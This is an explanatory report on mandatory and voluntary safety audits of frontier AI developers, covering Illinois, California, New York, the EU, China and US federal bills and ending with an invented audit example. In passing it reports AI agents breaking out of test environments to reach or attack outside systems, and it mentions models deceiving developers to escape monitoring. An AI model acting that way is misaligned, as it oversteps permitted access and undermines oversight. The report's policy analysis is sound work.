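# Mandatory audits of AI developers and the enforcement of compliance deadlines

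## What a mandatory audit regime consists of and where one exists

A mandatory audit regime for artificial intelligence is a set of laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to examine the dangers of those models, document their procedures for controlling them, and let an outside party check that they follow those procedures. Banks, listed companies, manufacturers and healthcare firms have long submitted their controls to routine independent testing, according to a commentary in the National Law Review, on the principle that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. The first American law to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers dates from 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and the audit requirement takes effect in 2028.

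### The basic terms

These laws apply to *frontier developers*, companies that train an AI model using more than a set amount of computing, commonly 10^26 operations. Most of the heavier duties apply to *large frontier developers*, whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, also exceeds a threshold, commonly $500 million. A large frontier developer's central document is its *safety framework*, which describes how it identifies, assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

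The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines that risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. European law is broader and also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

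In a *self-assessment*, the developer judges for itself whether it meets a requirement. An *evaluation* tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It may include red teaming, in which people look for weaknesses and ways to misuse the model. In an *independent audit*, an outside party examines whether the developer's claims are true and whether it has met its duties. The auditor may use evaluations as evidence.

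Suppose a company commits in its framework to test every new model, before release, for its ability to help design a pathogen. In the evaluation, testers give the model problems and score its answers. The auditor checks whether the company ran that test on the version it released, whether it did so before release, and what it did with the score. A company can therefore fail its audit even if its model is harmless, or pass and still release a dangerous model because its tests were poor. *Certification* goes further than an audit because a recognised body formally declares that a product or company meets a standard. A law can require that declaration before release.

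A developer's own staff, an outside auditor or the state can do the checking. The company's staff know its systems best, but they are judging their employer's product. An outside auditor is more independent, although the company usually chooses and pays it. The state can also test models itself. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would combine private auditing with government oversight. The largest developers would hire their own auditors, but only from organisations that a federal official had licensed, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

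### From coverage test to penalty

An audit is one step in a longer sequence, and Illinois has enacted a fairly complete version of that sequence. A coverage test determines which companies the law binds. Their main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. They assess themselves against it and publish summaries of the results. Once a year an outside auditor reviews their compliance, and a redacted copy of its report goes to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The company should then correct any problems the auditor found. If it has broken the law, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

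An auditor can measure compliance only against written duties, and in Illinois the developer writes much of what it is audited against. The Illinois General Assembly listed the topics a framework must cover, from the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) to the risks of using models inside the company. It left the developer to set the danger thresholds and choose the safeguards. A company with an ambitious framework could therefore fail an audit that a company with a modest one would pass.

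Correction is the other weak step, because the audit report must include any recommendations for improving compliance, but Illinois sets no deadline for the developer to adopt them. The pressure to adopt them comes from publication and from the penalty a developer faces for breaching its own framework.

### Whom the law covers

The figure of 10^26 operations is the total number of calculations used to train a model, not a measure of a computer's speed. In Illinois, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. Computing serves as a proxy for capability because a company can add up its operations before anyone has tested the model, whereas dangerous abilities are discovered only in testing, and sometimes late.

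The proxy misses capable models that took less computing to train. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported 2.788 million chip-hours for the full training of its V3 model of December 2024. The chip, the Nvidia H800, performs at most about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. At that peak rate, the full training would take roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek built on V3 to make R1, a model with strong reasoning ability, in January 2025.

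The count also leaves out the computing a model uses while it answers a question. This omission has grown more important. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by an international group of experts, attributes much stronger performance on complex problems to further training and to computing at the time of use. The report defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold, because the frontier moves and because a model's tools and permissions affect what it can do. This definition covers efficient models, but it leaves companies less certain whether the law applies to them.

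Revenue is a proxy for a company's size, and so for its ability to pay for safety staff, lawyers and auditors. The $500 million test exempts university groups and small firms, while the rule on affiliates covers a small AI unit that belongs to a large conglomerate. The test also exempts a laboratory that trains a very large model on investors' money before it sells much. Because Illinois uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a company whose sales jump in the spring does not meet the test until the following January. A frontier developer below the threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it needs neither a framework nor an audit.

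Several federal proposals would add spending to the test. Anthropic's draft bill builds on a framework the company published in June 2026. Under that framework, the rules would cover a developer of very large models once its yearly AI revenue passes $500 million or its yearly AI research budget passes $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would define a "large" developer as one with both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion, and only these developers would have to retain an outside verifier. A frontier developer with steady revenue of $600 million a year would face an annual audit in Illinois but none under the FRONTIER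 Act. The European Union uses lower thresholds than the American states and can designate smaller models individually.

### Why audits became a live issue in 2026

Lawmakers had discussed compulsory outside review for years, but events in the summer of 2026 gave the idea much wider support. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human help) attacked business and government websites while their developers were testing their ability to hack. The heads of leading AI companies afterwards committed to evaluation by independent third parties. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems from test environments without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants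 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In July, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act in Congress cited one such break-out from that week in a statement that the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published with the bill. The incidents cannot explain the Illinois law, because the state's legislature had already passed the bill in May, by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

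### The regimes in December 2026

Most governments that regulate frontier AI still rely on what developers report about themselves. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation and places further duties on those whose models pose systemic risk, but according to CSIS, its text does not require third-party evaluation. China regulates through administrative rules, and its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers of certain services offered to the public to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. South Korea's AI Basic Act, a comprehensive statute, does not generally require developers to hire an outside safety auditor.

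Bills in California and New York at one stage required developers to use outside reviewers, but legislators removed that requirement before the final text. Developers must now disclose only whether they used any. California has since passed a law on standards for independent verification organizations, which would employ AI auditors, but it doesn't require developers to use one. Illinois kept the requirement for outside review, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats this as the most significant difference between the three states.

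| Regime | In force? | Outside safety audit compulsory? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act | Yes, in phases; general-purpose model duties since August 2025 | No | European Commission, through its AI Office, and national authorities |
| China: Interim Measures on generative AI | Yes, since August 2023 | No; security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries |
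| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Yes, since January 2026 | No | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| California: SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | No; the developer discloses any use of outside evaluators | State Attorney General |
| New York: RAISE Act | No; from January 2027 | No | State Attorney General |
| Illinois: SB 315 | No; from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year, for large frontier developers | State Attorney General |
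| US federal bills | No; Congress has passed none | The FRONTIER Act as introduced would require outside verification of "very large" developers | Under that bill, the US Attorney General and participating state Attorneys General |

The Illinois audit requirement is a state law, and the United States has no national one. Its reach may still extend well beyond the state, since any large frontier developer that deploys a model even partly in Illinois must register there. The act also provides for a future federal regime by letting developers follow designated federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

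No federal rule requires audits of AI developers yet. The FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported three serious frontier bills as of 4 December: a revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act, then still a discussion draft, and the MONITOR Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require official approval before any release.

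*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Representative Lori Trahan's office still expected the FRONTIER Act to federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but none of the three current versions would override stronger state laws. That change may have lost the bill some Republican support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the revisions. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

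Verification is also scarce outside the jurisdictions in the table. The World Internet Conference experts examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability.

### The voluntary alternative: the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

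1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to unintended hacking;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
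4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of both and makes sure that repairs follow.

On paper, the accord resembles the middle of the Illinois sequence, and its fourth layer makes clearer than Illinois does who is responsible for correcting problems. But it lacks the first and last parts of that sequence, mandatory coverage and enforcement. The accord applies only to companies that sign it, so a new laboratory can avoid its commitments by not signing. No agency supervises compliance, and there is no penalty for a breach; Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the National Law Review commentary, the signatories also set no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and did not commit to publishing the audit reports. Without published reports, the public may have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed.

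The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the approach. Companies can choose an auditor without government licensing, which Cato thinks avoids much of the rigidity of regulation. The Federal Trade Commission might also act against a company that breaks a public promise, which would give the accord some legal force, but this is untested, and Cato itself asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust". Supporters of legislation worry that companies will test their models for show. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied in the same report that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only because the law demands it.

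It has since become less clear whether audits are voluntary. In early December the White House's SI Force, which works on "super intelligence", gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. No law passed by Congress requires these audits. It is hard to tell what a company could face for missing the deadline, and Cato had already warned that the accord leaves the executive wide discretion over sanctions. Cato named export controls as one possible sanction. The government had used them in June to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

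## Self-assessment: what developers must report about themselves

In a self-assessment, the developer tests its model for dangerous abilities, compares the results with a standard, decides whether its safeguards are enough and reports the conclusion. California, New York and the European Union's code of practice let the developer set most of the standard. The Chinese state sets the standard itself, including the number of test questions.

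### California and New York

California's approach comes from a panel of academics that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The panel's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), found that AI companies had not settled on norms for what to disclose and that key areas remained opaque. It recommended "trust but verify", in which companies would publish information about their systems and independent mechanisms would check their claims. SB 53, the act that followed, does more for disclosure than for checking. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as very light-touch.

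*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the act, defends this approach as a way to gather evidence while the science is unsettled. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government can use that evidence to write better rules later.

The act's text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an archive of AI laws, lists ten subjects that a large frontier developer must cover in its safety framework. They include:

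- how it sets and tests the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- which safeguards it applies when a model reaches them;
- how it reviews both before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- how it handles the risk that a model used internally will get round the company's oversight.

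As in Illinois, the developer chooses its own capability thresholds and tests. New York's RAISE Act copies most of this structure, and the two states require almost the same documents.

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, with redactions |
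| Transparency report | At or before release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone, on the developer's website | Yes, with redactions |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: a new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
| Critical safety incident report | California: within 15 days. New York: within 72 hours | The same two offices | Only in anonymised yearly reports |

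Every frontier developer's transparency report must give basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. Because the states ask only for summaries, the developer need not publish its test questions or raw scores. It can include all of this information in the system card, the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model.

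The summaries of internal use cover a period that the public cannot see, since a company may use a powerful model for its own research and programming long before release, or never release it. The developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made of the risks of such use, so the duty arises only once an assessment exists. The obligation to make one comes from the developer's own framework. In California the developer can also choose a different reasonable schedule for the summaries by informing the state in writing. In New York the office has to agree to the schedule, according to the bill print, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

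Both states let a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator may later be able to obtain that version, but nobody outside the company reviews redactions when they are made.

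New York is stricter in several smaller ways. Its developers must describe their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's act. The 72-hour period for reporting an incident starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so delaying a formal finding does not extend the deadline. Large developers must also file a statement of who owns them, and the new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

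Both states require incident reports only in narrow circumstances. Developers must report the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's systems during a test, as happened several times in 2026, would probably not count if it didn't hurt or deceive anyone. Such gaps are common. The World Internet Conference experts found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

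### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and test those models, and a 2025 code of practice sets out one way to do it. Under the code's safety and security chapter, each signatory writes its own framework, assesses its models against it and gives the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting that model on the European market.

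The chapter specifies more of the content than California's act does. The risks it lists include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The chapter also includes human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. It forbids the company to proceed when the risk is unacceptable, although the company decides what level of risk is acceptable. The code expects signatories to bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions.

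In the EU, developers also report to a regulator with stronger powers. The AI Office can supervise models after release, and the Commission can impose fines, whereas California's Office of Emergency Services mainly collects and reviews reports.

The code has limited legal effect, however. A provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but Schwab and colleagues point out that only a harmonised European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and none yet exists for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amending law, removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The code therefore binds only the companies that sign it, and others must comply with the AI Act in another way.

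### China: a pass mark set by the state

Besides the security assessment and the filing, China's interim measures of 2023 provide for government inspections of services with significant public influence, for records about datasets and for the labelling of AI-generated content, according to Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, set numerical thresholds for the assessment in February 2024, in a document called TC260-003. A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, company staff must read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data and find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software must then screen at least a tenth of the data, with a pass rate of 98%. To test the model's answers, the company must write at least 2,000 questions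 and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse. So that a model that refuses everything can't pass, it must refuse no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer.

The company can do all this itself or hire an outside body, and it submits the results with its filing. Two companies' results can be compared, unlike two Californian frameworks. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass.

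A test set by the state doesn't remove the problem of self-assessment if the company administers it, partly because the result depends on which questions are sampled. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 89%, just below the passing mark, would still pass about one time in six on a random sample of 1,000 questions. If the company privately drew six fresh samples and reported only the best result, the model would pass about two times in three.

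The Chinese test also covers different risks, mainly whether a service's output contains politically forbidden content, discrimination or infringements of other people's rights. A service could meet every percentage and still run on a model that is good at breaking into computer networks. Under the Californian design, a developer that recognises such a risk can add a test for it without waiting for a new standard, but the developer can also leave the test out.

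### Self-assessment in twenty jurisdictions

Self-assessment is also the norm outside the countries that host frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues studied the EU and 19 places with no such developer, from Australia to Kenya. As of 30 July 2026, they found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Ninety provided for self-assessment and thirty allowed assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions offer a choice between the two and are counted in both figures, so the figures cannot be added.

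The researchers worked from the text of each law or policy and normally made one record for each section. They included a section only if it directed an identified actor to measure or check something and specified what that was. For example, they excluded a duty to hold a yearly audit if the section gave no indication of what the auditor examines. They split a section into several records when its checks applied at different points in a model's life. AI tools helped extract much of the material, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

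The 136 provisions include guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills as well as statutes. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those impose a check on the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act. A long guidance document can also contribute many records, and the state of New South Wales alone supplies 13 of Australia's 25. The figure of 90 therefore reflects what governments write on the subject, not how many companies assess themselves or how well. The authors also warn against generalising from their hand-picked sample.

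The survey's findings on what follows an assessment are more troubling than the count. The survey groups provisions on assessing systemic risk separately, and fewer than a quarter of these require anyone to share the result with a named authority, while 65% expressly do not. Most of the evaluation provisions name a kind of test but give no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure, so a developer complies by running the test, whatever the score.

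Independent checks tend to come from older kinds of regulation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, for example, tells the financial institutions it licenses to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. It extended rules that banks had for their suppliers before AI.

### How a self-assessment can mislead

A developer that writes its own standard can make it too vague to fail. California's act requires a company to describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties. A company could answer that it considers external testing where appropriate, and it would be very hard to prove that it hadn't. It is untested whether the Attorney General would accept such a framework as compliant, and Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make. New York's law requires developers to answer "in detail", which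 gives its regulator firmer grounds to object to a vague framework.

A developer in either state can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, if a developer has promised to withhold any model that scores above 50 on a weapons test and its new model scores 60, the text appears to let it raise the limit to 70, release the model and explain the change up to a month later. The public can then compare the two versions. This can do real harm to a company that cares about its reputation, but only after it has decided to release the model.

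Selective disclosure is harder to detect than either, because outsiders see only what the company chose to write. A company may run several tests and emphasise the reassuring results, or describe a worrying result in mild terms. Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results. Poor records make the problem worse, and developers who work on several projects at once often treat documentation as optional.

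California and New York try to limit this with a ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The ban works best on specific claims. If a company writes that it ran five tests before release but it ran three, the records can prove it wrong. The ban has little effect on a company that makes no specific claim, and none on one that never looked for a danger. Both states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which protects an honest developer whose weak test missed something. California's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that lies breaks the act but faces no civil penalty under it.

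Employees will often be the ones who discover that a developer has lied. California forbids developers to punish certain staff for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to its directors each quarter, excluding any director accused in a report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action against them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

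These protections cover only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a test never took place must rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers. Even a well-protected employee can report only problems that staff know about. A whistleblower can reveal that managers hid a bad result, but is much less likely to reveal that a test was too easy, because the staff who designed it may believe it was good.

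### How American defence contractors graded themselves

AI developers have not reported under these laws for long enough to show how far their claims differ from the facts. The US Department of Defense has a longer record with self-reporting on cybersecurity. Since the end of 2017 it has required contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. At first it relied largely on the contractors' own claims that they complied. In July 2019 the department's Inspector General reported that a small group of contractors it had audited did not consistently meet the requirements, including basic ones such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication.

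From late 2020, contractors had to calculate a score and file it with the department. A contractor that meets every requirement scores 110. It loses one, three or five points for most of the requirements it misses, and the lowest possible score is −203.

A self-reported score can be far from the actual one. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, filed a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142, but it corrected the figure only in June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena. In March 2025 it settled with the Justice Department for $4.6 million. The case began with a whistleblower's lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a federal law that, unlike California's AI act, gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers.

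One settlement is weak evidence about the average contractor, because prosecutors pursue the worst cases, and the Inspector General's sample was not random either. Together, the two sources show that some scores were false or mistaken, and that some of these went uncorrected for years because the department relied on self-reporting.

The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. The first phase began to appear in contracts in November 2025 and relied mainly on self-assessment. The department scheduled a second phase for November 2026, when many contractors with sensitive information would need a certificate from an outside assessor. Contractors that hold only less sensitive information continue to assess themselves, against a shorter list of requirements. In every case, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still complies.

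This gradual approach gives assessors time to build capacity and saves the expensive check for the contracts where an error would matter most. It also depends on a common list of requirements, which the American AI laws lack. The consultant could contradict MORSECORP's score because both were scoring the same 110 requirements, whereas each large frontier developer in California writes its own list.

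## The independent audit: scope, access and report

Illinois adds an independent audit to developers' self-reporting. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026). The act's audit clause sets out what the auditor may see and what the report must contain.

### The Illinois audit clause

Every large frontier developer must retain a third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. The duty starts in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly did not set a date for the auditor to finish or specify what period the audit must cover. The only deadline runs from the day the developer receives the report, so a slow audit can delay publication for a long time.

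Section 10 deals with the framework, the transparency reports on new models, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on false statements, so the auditor has to check more than whether staff followed the framework. If a company claimed in a transparency report that it had tested a model's ability to plan a cyberattack, the audit covers whether that claim is true.

The audit doesn't cover the duties to report critical safety incidents, register with the state and protect whistleblowers, because these are in other sections of the act. The auditor may still look at how the developer handled an incident, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. But the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer told the state within 72 hours. Yet a federal regime can stand in for the Illinois one only if its audits cover incident reporting.

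The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It may impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the company's premises, keep them confidential and leave without notes or copies. These rules protect trade secrets and model weights, but they make the audit harder to check later, because an auditor without copies cannot show a reviewer the evidence behind a finding.

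The clause mentions neither staff nor computer systems. A developer may arrange interviews or let the auditor query its models, but if it refused, the auditor would have to argue that a conversation or a running model counts as "materials". The audit clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) avoids this doubt by listing personnel, records and systems as well.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to a detailed body of rules. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), standards for assessing frontier AI are only beginning to form, and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have to choose many of their own methods.

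Their report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the explanation and rationale for each, and any recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including how it appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible;
- the names of the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have and the auditor's procedures for managing them;
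- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The act does not define "substantially" or "material", although both words are important. A finding of material deviation gives the Attorney General a starting point for a lawsuit, so developers will have good reason to argue that a lapse was immaterial. The report need not mention immaterial lapses.

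Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions, on the same grounds as for its other documents. The clause gives auditors no say in the redactions and no formal way to object if they think the published version hides an important finding.

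Officials may not see the full version either. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, found no provision explicitly entitling any state body to an unredacted copy. The act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the agency or the Attorney General from public-records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through an investigation. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

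### Three questions an audit can answer

An audit of an AI developer can address three questions:

1. Did the company follow its own framework?
2. Is the framework adequate, so that a company that followed it would keep catastrophic risk acceptably low?
3. Is a particular model safe?

A company might commit in its framework to withhold any model that scores above 80 on a virology test, when experienced virologists score 50. It could release a model that scores 75 without breaking that commitment, but the threshold is probably too high and the model may be dangerous.

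The Illinois audit covers the first question, and also whether the company published what the act requires and whether its statements were true. It does not cover whether the framework is adequate. A framework must describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards, so an auditor can confirm that a review took place, but the report need not say whether the reviewers reached the right conclusion. The auditor's recommendations also concern only how to improve compliance.

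An auditor needs a standard from outside the company to judge adequacy. Assessing safety is harder still, because the auditor must test the model and then judge how people will use and modify it. Even if testers find no dangerous ability with the methods and time they have, they cannot prove that none exists.

California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, came closer to requiring an audit of safety itself. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and from January 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. An auditor would have found it hard to check compliance with that ban without judging the risk. An early version of its successor, SB 53, would have required yearly audits only of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give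 the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly.

Two federal proposals go further than Illinois. The first is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that House members released in June 2026. It would require a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire a licensed verification organisation to check its compliance and assess whether its framework was adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

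The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. As introduced in July, it divides the work into two checks. Every "large" developer would need a yearly compliance audit, which the bill describes in wording very close to that of Illinois. A "very large" developer would also need a licensed verifier to assess continually whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. A developer that had revenue of $600 million a year and had spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years would therefore face a compliance audit under the bill as well as in Illinois, but not the assessment of adequacy.

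| Check | Who must undergo it | What it examines | What the government receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance with the framework and the rest of Section 10 | A redacted report |
| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance and adequacy | The verifier's audit reports |
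| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Compliance with the framework | A redacted report, and an unredacted copy under the bill's general rule on redactions |
| FRONTIER Act: ongoing assessment | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over 36 months | Adequacy | The full report |

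The FRONTIER Act treats safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. This gives verifiers a standard that the company did not write, but it is very hard to apply. For example, a model with expected benefits of $20 billion might also cause an accident costing $1 trillion. The model passes if the chance of the accident is 1%, because the expected loss is $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3%, because the expected loss is $30 billion. It is hard to see how any test of a model could distinguish between those two probabilities.

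The procedure is more practical than the standard. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the developer and a new Under Secretary of Commerce at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would correct, and the verifier would have another seven days to judge whether those corrections were enough. If new information overturned an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to say so within seven days. A federal official could review redactions that looked too broad. Illinois has none of these steps, so its audit report could be out of date for most of a year.

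### A worked example: auditing an invented company

The company, the figures and the findings in this example are invented. Halden Labs, a large frontier developer, hires an auditor to review its compliance with the Illinois act during 2029.

The auditor first lists the 50 commitments in Halden's 40-page framework that evidence could confirm or contradict. The list leaves out Halden's promise of "a thoughtful approach to outside testing" because no evidence could contradict it. The auditor then decides how much evidence to examine for each commitment. Halden released only six models in the year, so the auditor checks every release. It had 400 staff departures, so the auditor checks a random sample of 60.

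| Commitment | Evidence examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Test the final version of every model for biological and cyber capabilities before release | Test logs and release records for all six models | Engineers changed one model after its biology test and released it without a new test |
| Remove departing employees' access to model weights within five working days | Access records for 60 of 400 departures | Three removals were late, the slowest by a week |
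| Obtain written approval from the safety committee for every release | Minutes for all six releases | No deviation |

The auditor compares the log of the biology test with the release record and finds that Halden tested one saved version of the model but released another, saved nine days later. Halden explains that its engineers thought the change was too small to matter. At the auditor's request, Halden runs the test on the released version, which scores well below the danger threshold.

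The auditor still treats the lapse as material because the biology test is meant to inform the release decision, and Halden made that decision without a result for the model it was releasing. Halden was lucky that the model scored well, but it had not followed its procedure.

The late removals are harder to judge. Three of the 60 sampled departures, or 5%, had late removals, which suggests about 20 among all 400 departures, although a sample this size is compatible with anything from roughly 5 to 50. According to the access logs, none of the three former employees used their accounts after leaving. A second control, which blocks access from outside the building, was working throughout. The auditor decides that the lapse is immaterial and tells Halden privately to automate the removals. An auditor more worried about the theft of model weights might reasonably have decided otherwise.

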